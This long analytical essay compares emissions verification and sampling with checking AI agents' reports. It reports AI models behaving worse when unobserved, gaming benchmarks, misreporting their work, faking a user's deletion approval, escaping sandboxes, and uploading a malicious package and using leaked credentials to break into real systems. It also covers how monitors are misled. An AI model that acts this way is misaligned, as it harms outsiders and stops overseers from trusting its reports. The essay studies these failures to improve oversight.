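HFC-23 from every factory accumulates in the atmosphere, so researchers could measure the total and tell that the reports were far too low without knowing where most of the gas came from. No instrument measures a total for an AI system's conduct. A false police tip, a deleted test and a copied password have no common unit and don't accumulate anywhere. A checker has to search for each kind of misconduct and can't be sure that the search is complete. When Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, nothing in the 141,000 transcripts indicated that a case was missing.

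Some quantities can be added up, and checking their totals can at least expose gaps in the records. If an agent's tool log accounted for 40 megabytes of network traffic but a separate device on the network counted 55, the missing 15 megabytes would prove that something went unlogged, much as the HFC-23 gap proves that someone's figures are wrong. Developers could likewise compare the computing time they paid for with the time their transcripts account for.

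Matching data totals would be much less reassuring than matching figures for a gas. Every tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate equally, but the importance of a megabyte depends on its contents, which could be a holiday photograph or a company's passwords. A false tip might take up only a few hundred bytes, too few to distinguish from normal variation in the total.

### Would a sealed environment solve the problem?

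A developer could reply that it doesn't need a total if it records everything. It could put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and send every command and network request through a gateway that logs them. If the agent can act only through the gateway, the log covers all its actions, including undeclared ones. The gateway would resemble a gas meter in the only chimney of an otherwise airtight plant.

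This is a good answer for many tasks, such as repairing a program on a machine with no internet connection. The log would be independent, traceable and nearly complete. But this depends on the machine being sealed off, and the incidents of 2026 show that developers can be wrong about whether it is. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its own models escaped a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

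Anthropic's own sandbox has a better record. The company ran automated monitors over recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary to reach something off limits. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It now recommends checking the configuration before every cybersecurity test and having the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second sandbox.

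The log also needs protection from the agent. In Anthropic's case studies of misaligned agents, one agent altered records and another mislabeled a transcript. Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview also mentions rare cases of "active obfuscation" by earlier versions. A gateway should therefore write its log to a machine that the agent can't reach. The developer's staff could still edit or delete the log, so an outside checker would need a copy or some other proof that nobody had changed it.

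Even a perfect log of actions isn't enough to check every self-report. It would show that an agent gave up on a problem after three attempts, but not whether the agent could have solved it. Checking an agent's stated reason for an action would still require reruns, which are easier in a sealed environment because outside changes can't affect them.

The largest limitation is that many useful tasks can't take place in a sealed environment. An agent that searches the web, books travel or fills in forms has to act on other people's systems, and its log doesn't record what happens inside them. In the university case, Anthropic's transcript could show which commands Claude sent and what came back, but only the university could check what else had changed on its server. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new safeguards work.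 That makes its tests easier to monitor but less like the work customers give Claude.

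## How many reports must be checked, and which ones?

A log can expose a false report only if someone compares the two. Checkers rarely have time to do that thoroughly for every report, so they check a sample. A few hundred random checks will usually reveal a common problem but will almost certainly miss a very rare one. To find rare problems, a checker needs some idea of which reports are likely to contain them.

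### The chance of finding a false report

Suppose that 1% of an agent's reports are false, and that a checker picks reports at random and always recognizes a false one. The chance that the first report is true is 0.99. The chance that the first two are both true is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The same reasoning works for any number of checks n and any share of false reports f:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

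If 1% of reports are false, ten checks have a 10% chance of finding one, 100 checks have a 63% chance and 300 have a 95% chance. The rarer false reports are, the more checks it takes:

| Share of reports that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If the total number of reports is large, it hardly affects how many must be checked. A random sample of 300 is about as informative for 10 million reports as for 100,000, which helps anyone checking an AI system that writes millions of them.

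When there are few reports, sampling saves little work. Quebec's carbon market has roughly 130 emitters. If one of them filed a false report, checking 100 reports would give a 77% chance of finding it, and checking 124 would raise that to 95%. Quebec's government rechecks every emitter's report each year, according to Dünnenberger and colleagues. It regularly finds mistakes in the parts that accredited verifiers don't cover, such as carbon dioxide from burning plant matter.

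The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that the checker recognizes every false report. If the checker misses half of the false reports it sees, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%. Clustering can reduce the chance much further. Suppose an agent works on 100 projects of equal size, and all its false reports come from one project where the test server is broken. A checker who reads 100 reports from each of three randomly chosen projects has only a 3% chance of including that project. If the checker instead draws the 300 reports at random from all the projects, the chance of catching at least one false report is still 95%.

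### What a clean sample rules out

If 300 random checks find nothing, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual way to set an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample became unlikely, meaning a chance below 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

When f is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᶠ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the limit is roughly:

f ≈ 3 / n

If 300 checks find no false reports, the upper limit on the rate of false reports is about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 3,000 checks find none, the limit is 0.1%. One false report among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

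Ruling out a false-report rate of one in a million takes about 3 million checks that find no false reports. At that rate, an agent that wrote 10 million reports a week would file about ten false ones each week. If a person needed ten minutes for each check, the checks would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Automated checks at one cent each would cost $30,000 in total.

Some of the worst conduct is rarer still. In the search described in the previous section, Anthropic scanned every one of about 481 million transcripts and found four serious break-ins, or about one per 120 million transcripts. A random sample of 3 million would have had only a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Although these cases were not false reports, the most harmful false reports could plausibly be as rare.

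### When most flags are wrong

When false reports are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct alarms, as in the previous section's probe example. Suppose an automated checker examines 10,000 reports, of which 1% are false. If it catches 90% of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it flags 90 false reports and 495 true ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

The checker is still useful, because only ten of the 9,415 reports it didn't flag are false. That is about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all reports. But a reader who assumed every flag was correct would conclude that 5.85% of all reports were false, almost six times the true figure.

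Anyone who knows the checker's error rates can correct that estimate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which gives the correct 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. Suppose tests of the checker put the false-flag rate at 5% when it was really 5.5%. With the same 5.85% flag rate, the analyst would still estimate 1%, more than double the true rate of 0.4%.

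A second check helps more. If another checker with the same error rates examines the 585 flagged reports, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, it will flag 81 false reports and about 25 true ones, so about 77% of its flags will be right. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 false reports, while the first check alone misses ten. If the checkers are two copies of the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and then the second check would add little.

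False flags also make the rule for clean samples harder to apply. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of true reports will flag about 15 in a sample of 300 even if every report is true. The 3/n limit is therefore valid only after someone has investigated each flag and confirmed that the report was true.

### Making a false report unprofitable

Checks can also discourage false reports. A reporter that weighs costs against benefits has no reason to lie if:

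chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from lying

The penalty here is everything the reporter loses when caught, including any money it must pay back. If a regulator checks 20% of reports and a check always exposes a lie, the penalty must be at least five times the gain. The hypothetical coal plant in the first section saved €3.2 million by understating its emissions, so it would have to lose at least €16 million. If a check had only a 50% chance of exposing a lie, the overall chance of detection would fall to 10% and the required penalty would double to €32 million.

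China's fines for non-compliance are now five to ten times the illegal gain, according to Dünnenberger and colleagues. The expected fine therefore at least equals the gain if the chance of detection is at least 20% for the lowest fines and 10% for the highest. Random audits of offset projects are often rarer than that. Verra, which runs a large registry of offset credits, audits up to 5% of its projects at random each year, according to the World Bank's *Robust MRV Approaches*, a draft guide for governments. At 5%, the fine would have to be 20 times the gain, and a project would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a random audit.

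Some evidence suggests that fines improve compliance more than extra inspections do. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across a US state by about two thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other plants as on the fined plant, apparently because the fine strengthened the regulator's reputation. An additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection, and non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Inspections are still necessary because a regulator can't fine a violation it doesn't know about.

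None of this helps with honest mistakes. In Alberta, most non-compliance results from simple errors, and the province usually just makes the emitter correct and resubmit the report. It generally reserves harsher measures for emitters that meant to give false information.

An AI system doesn't pay fines, but a developer could apply the same arithmetic to rewards in training. This is an inference and not a method that a developer has described. Suppose a model earns one point for reporting success and none for admitting failure, and a grader checks 20% of the reports. A model that falsely claims success keeps the point 80% of the time. For lying to earn nothing on average, a false claim that the grader catches must score −4:

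0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0

If the grader gave every lie it found a score of −1, lying would still earn 0.6 points on average, so training would continue to favor it.

### How emissions verifiers choose what to check

An EU verifier doesn't check a fixed percentage of a plant's records. The European Commission's verification regulation, in the text in force on 1 January 2025, requires it to consider three risks:

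- Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before any controls, for instance because coal varies from one delivery to the next.
- Control risk is the chance that the plant's own checks fail to prevent or correct such a misstatement.
- Detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too.

The regulation doesn't give a formula for combining the three risks, but multiplying them illustrates how they relate. If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, the verifier needs a detection risk of 10% to keep the overall risk at 2%. If the plant improved its controls and cut the control risk to 10%, the verifier could accept a detection risk of 40% and do much less testing.

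The verifier must also consider the materiality level and how much each piece of data contributes to the total. Suppose the coal supplier's records list 1,000 deliveries of 400 tonnes to the hypothetical plant. Each delivery produces 960 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the operator would have to leave out about 20 of them, or 2%, to reach the limit of 19,200 tonnes. By the formula above, a random sample of 150 deliveries gives at least a 95% chance of finding one of those 20. At a plant with a 5% limit, a sample of 60 would be enough. The emission factor applies to all 1,000 deliveries, so the verifier should examine the laboratory work behind it much more closely than any one invoice.

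This sample has to come from the supplier's list, because a delivery that the operator left out may not appear in the plant's own files. The regulation therefore requires verifiers to cross-check data against outside sources. Similarly, the sample for an AI agent should come from the log, because someone who samples only the agent's reports can't find a task that the agent never reported.

When a sampled record is wrong, the verifier must ask the operator for the main causes, not just have the record corrected. It must then decide whether to enlarge the sample and which part of the whole data set the operator has to correct. If a scale read 3% low in March, for example, the operator would have to correct every delivery in March, including those outside the sample.

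Site visits also depend on risk. A verifier may skip one if its risk analysis supports that, it can get all the data remotely and the plant meets certain conditions. A smaller plant might qualify if it burns only natural gas, uses standard factors and has a meter accurate enough for billing. The regulator must approve the decision except for plants with very low emissions. But the verifier must always visit in three situations:

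- It is checking that plant's emissions for the first time.
- It did not visit in either of the previous two years.
- The monitoring plan changed significantly during the year.

These triggers would be easy to adapt for AI, although no source makes this comparison. A developer could require a thorough check whenever it releases a new version of a model or gives the model a new tool, even if the old version had a good record.

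Other programs also combine general checks with targeted ones. Each year, Alberta picks a small sample of risky reports and pays a second verifier to recheck them, which has helped correct errors the first verifier missed. Australia's regulator concentrates its audits on offset projects that are large, technically complex or in risky locations, according to the World Bank. California audits the verifiers by rechecking their work on a sample of projects.

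### What happened when inspections became random

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared random inspections with ones the regulator chose. The experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received the extra inspections and the other 479 served as a comparison. Each of the 481 was due one guaranteed inspection a year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the three remaining quarters, for an average of about three a year.

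Doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random inspections went to the wrong plants, because those inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose itself.

They then used the results to build a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. When free to choose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though it had poor information about the plants. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

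The threefold advantage was estimated with a model rather than measured directly in the experiment, and the model assumes that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution as much as it could. Officials who protected their friends' plants would do worse. As J-PAL notes, fixed rules exist partly to stop regulators from pursuing their own goals. The experiment also shows why a regulator should keep some random inspections. Without them, the researchers could not have measured how much better the regulator's choices were than chance.

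Evidence from Texas suggests that targeting inspections by the owner's record across all its plants works better than targeting by each plant's own record. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) analyzed 7,379 plants subject to rules on water pollution or hazardous waste. The Texas regulator scores each plant on its own record and, separately, on the record of all plants with the same owner. The researchers simulated an increase in inspections that raised the average plant's chance of a visit by 10 percentage points. They looked mainly at firms with several plants and estimated the social cost of pollution from the regulator's own priorities. Compared with untargeted inspections, targeting by the plant's record lowered that cost by 55.3%, and targeting by the owner's record lowered it by 76.2%.

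Of the 76.2%, 67.5 points came from a change in the owners' behavior. A violation at one plant brought more inspections to the owner's other plants, so owners had a reason to keep all of them clean. The other 8.7 points came from better information about where to inspect.

Copies of one AI model resemble plants with the same owner, so a false report by one copy is a reason to check others doing similar work. Checking them would presumably bring the smaller of the two benefits. The larger benefit requires someone who expects the extra checks and can change how all the copies behave. A developer can do that through training, but a copy working on one task cannot.

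### A weekly sample for a coding agent

A computer can compare a report such as "All 212 tests passed" with a log entry with almost no effort, so a developer could run an automated check on every report. Most of the effort would go into dealing with the reports that the check flags.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a coding agent writes 100,000 reports a week, of which 610 are false. The automated checker has the same error rates as before, and a person needs ten minutes to investigate each flag. If the checker examined every report, it would catch 549 false ones but also flag almost 5,000 true ones. Investigating all the flags would take about 920 hours a week, the full-time work of 23 people.

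The developer could instead check 3,000 reports, chosen as a stratified sample. That means dividing the reports into groups and deciding separately how many to check in each:

| Group | Reports | False | Checked | False reports caught | True reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on payments, passwords or live systems | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 18 | 49 |
| Other work with a warning sign in the log | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 90 | 45 |
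| Everything else | 95,000 | 190 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 610 | 3,000 | 110 | 144 |

The stratified sample produces about 254 flags, which one person could investigate in roughly 42 hours. It catches 110 false reports on average, while a simple random sample of 3,000 reports would catch about 16. The difference is greatest for reports about payments, passwords and live systems, where mistakes do the most harm. The stratified sample catches 18 of the 20 false reports in this group, while a simple random sample would usually catch none.

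Targeting reports with warning signs also makes each flag more likely to be correct. Two thirds of the flags in that group are correct, compared with fewer than 4% in the routine group, even though the checker is equally accurate in both.

Choosing the right reports to check depends on good warning signs. Candidates include an edited test file, a tool that failed, and an assigned file that the agent never opened. The file-review experiment described earlier provides some evidence for the last sign, since most runs with an unopened file ended in a misleading report. A checker can find those runs using only a list of the files that the agent opened.

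The routine group is the only part of the sample that can reveal a problem for which nobody has thought of a warning sign, and it contains almost a third of all the false reports. These are reasons to keep checking it, even though it gets a third of the checks and yields fewer than 2% of the catches. In about one week in six, the 1,000 routine checks would catch none of the group's 190 false reports. A week with no catches would be compatible with more than 300 false reports in the group.

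A developer that published the raw result would badly overstate the problem, because 110 false reports in 3,000 checks is 3.7%, while the true rate is 0.61%. Each catch has to count for the reports that it represents. That is one report in the first group, four in the second and 95 in the third:

(18 × 1) + (90 × 4) + (1.8 × 95) = 549

Dividing by 0.9, to allow for the false reports the checker misses, gives the correct total of 610. The estimate for a single week would be rough, since catching one more false report in the routine group adds about 105 to the total. Pooling several weeks would make the estimate steadier if the model and its tools stayed the same.

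The developer should also follow up each false report it finds, as an EU verifier would. If two false reports in the routine group came from the same broken test server, the developer should check every report that relied on that server. The random checks have to be unpredictable, because an agent that could tell which reports would be checked might be accurate only in those.

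## Do reporters behave differently when they know they are being checked?

Some do, and two cases from air-pollution control show how. One concerns fine particles and the other nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. Regulators limit both pollutants mainly because they damage people's health, so neither case is greenhouse-gas MRV. In both cases, someone also measured the pollution outside the official check.

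### Cleaner air every sixth day

US counties must keep fine particles below a national limit. Counties that exceed it face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Most particle monitors collect samples on filters that staff must replace and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. In 1993 it estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement.

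*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used NASA satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite estimates particle levels from how much sunlight the particles block, and it provided readings for both monitored and unmonitored days. Around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

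Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create a gap. He found none near sites that measured every day, or near more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. A gap of about 2.1% near 490 other sites disappeared after those sites closed.

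The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and disappeared when it had been far below the limit. A gap that large could change whether a county complies. Suppose a county's monitors recorded an average of 14.9 and the air was always 7% dirtier on unmonitored days. The county would pass, although its true average would be about 15.8.

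Factories rarely see last month's readings, and the EPA judges whole counties, so Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. But that difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it probably explains little of the gap. Agencies can also influence the record by switching monitors off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

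Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs that polluters could still exploit that schedule in some places. Continuous monitors would leave no unmonitored days, but at the pace Zou observed, the EPA's fine-particle monitors would not all be continuous until 2035. Unannounced random dates would also work, but they cost more to administer.

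### Cars that detected the test

Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. Software in the cars detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. Testing on random dates would not have caught this, because a surprise test in the same laboratory would have given the same clean result.

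In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times that limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests, and the company said the software affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

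The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests and would not describe them in advance. From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. That test initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less exact and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. A car that emitted 15 times the limit would still easily fail.

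The two cases need different remedies. Polluters who know only when they will be checked lose that advantage once the dates are unpredictable. A car that can detect the test will pass on any date, so the regulator has to remove the cues it detects or measure the car in ordinary use.

Even the satellite in Zou's study kept a predictable schedule, passing overhead at about 10:30 each morning. Its readings were still informative because nobody faced a penalty for them. If regulators used it to enforce limits, polluters could wait until the afternoon to pollute. Studies that Zou cites have found polluters increasing their emissions after sunset.

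### How often AI systems recognize a test

An AI system rarely has a schedule of tests. Like the Volkswagen, though, it may be able to recognize a test from signs that the task is artificial, such as an implausible company or an opportunity to cheat that looks planted. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

By late 2025, AI models' awareness of being tested was already interfering with safety tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test. Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected the model to recognize them even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent its real behavior.

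Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this distinction had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

A model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so counting its written mentions of testing misses some cases. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation, spread over many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. An early version of the model handled it well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned a test. A tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary language produced the description "a reward-model scoring example" for the exchange. The model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test,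 but only much later. Such tools can produce made-up descriptions, but this one produced similar descriptions at several points.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported how often awareness appeared to matter. An investigating model with access to the internals reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the shares were:

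| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from artificial scenarios, many of them extreme, so they don't show how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work. The measure is meant to exclude cases where a model notices a test but doesn't let it affect its choice. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the other results.

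### How much behavior changes

A simple way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without an announcement that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The announcement was one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
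|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated about 80% less often when it was told about the test. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that earlier findings of modest effects may not apply to newer models.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will make it look better than it is. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test. If Fable 5.2's two rates applied to recognized and unrecognized tests, then:

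measured cheating = r × 7% + (1 − r) × 34%

If the model recognized half the tests, the measured cheating rate would be 20.5%, although the model would cheat 34% of the time in real use. The true gap could be larger, because the model may have recognized some tests without the added line. It could be smaller if a model reacts more strongly to an explicit announcement than to its own suspicion.

Other results from the same post support the concern. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of planted temptations, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring was unintentionally exploitable. In some runs, it falsely stated that its solution used numbers slightly different from those in its code. At first, peralice read these statements before the code and believed them, nearly dismissing the automated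 graders' correct flags as false alarms.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

The opposite error can be more dangerous. The most serious of the four cybersecurity incidents described earlier involved Claude Mythos 5, which had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.

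Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. To find out whether it could have recognized that the internet was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its commands one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

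The researchers then returned to the moment before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. Only a plain statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

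Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may lean toward concluding that they are in one when they are unsure. However, Anthropic found no single root cause.

Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was in a benchmark, while Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify harmful acts. This may be because a benchmark implies that someone will judge the model's conduct, while a simulation implies that nobody can get hurt. That explanation is an inference, and differences between the models may matter more.

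Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that operators would not read its answer. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions were affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when researchers told it the answer would be a private note. When it did acknowledge possible harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

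The model's account misled its checkers too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. An automated monitor was misled in a similar way. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results. A checker should therefore examine the log before reading the model's explanation, just as an emissions verifier should check the coal scale readings before hearing the operator's.

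Mythos 5 had also harmed outsiders in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

### Checking ordinary work

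Sampling real use is the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. A model can't tell from the task that it may be checked, because the task is real and nobody has yet chosen it for review. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it found one session in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and quoted the user giving it, although the user had never written those words. Workarounds of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

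The main drawback of checking real sessions is the loss of privacy, because a person or another AI system has to read customers' code, contracts and medical questions. By the formula in the previous section, a developer would need to check about 30,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one in 10,000. A developer can instead sample its own staff's sessions, but engineers at an AI company do a narrower range of work than its customers. Real use also contains few of the most dangerous situations, such as an attempt to shut a model down.

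Staged tests can create those situations without exposing anyone's data, as long as the material is invented. Making them realistic is harder. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, some with copies of the company's internal code or sessions from real use. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly, partly because a session that one model produced can look unfamiliar to another. Small flaws, such as supposedly human messages that read as if an AI wrote them, can also reveal that a situation is a test.

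A staged test also covers only what its designers imagined. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built such a test afterward, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. This time the situation was in fact staged, so Anthropic can't be sure how far the rates apply to the real world.

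More realistic tests may therefore not keep up with models' growing ability to spot them. Developers could also measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running each scenario with and without a line announcing the test. They could then publish both rates. This requires extra runs but no customer data. A small difference would make the other results more credible, although a model that can hide its reaction could defeat this check as well.

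Checking after the fact works best for reports about actions. If software compares every report with its log, a model gains nothing by guessing which reports someone will check. Zou likewise found no gap at sites that measured particles every day. People don't have to read most sessions, but the developer must store logs of all of them, including private material, long enough to investigate.

Such checks come too late to prevent harm, and they can miss things, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did. Developers also need monitors that can stop an action in progress. Checkers can't determine from logs whether a model's reports about its reasons and dispositions are true, so they still have to stage tests, and a model that recognizes a test can behave differently.

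## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

A verifier can have as much reason to misreport as the firm it checks. If that firm also hires the verifier, the verifier may lose a client by finding a problem and face no consequences for missing one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found widespread false reporting by pollution auditors under that arrangement, and tested a reform that cut it by about 80%. The reform changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it also had someone else repeat some of their measurements, which may have mattered just as much.

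### Audits for less than they cost

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

The rules already included several common safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

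Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors could hardly have taken all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. The experiment ran alongside the one on random inspections described earlier. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The new system had four parts:

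1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on its accuracy.

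To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant. They expressed it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, and then combined the differences:

score = (average difference for water + average difference for air) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

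An auditor's score set its fee for all its assigned audits, so a few backchecks could affect a lot of income. An auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom one. If each plant had a 20% chance of a backcheck, there was an 89% chance that at least one of the ten plants would be checked.

### What the backchecks found

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that they might. For fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

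The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor bribed to hide pollution would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a number just under the limit because that was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

Auditors reported that 84.5% of readings across all pollutants met the limits, but 55.7% of backcheck readings did. About 29% of the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued. For dust, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

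About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of readings, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Closure warnings and power cuts made up over 70% of its actions when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate. The estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good evidence that those readings were real.

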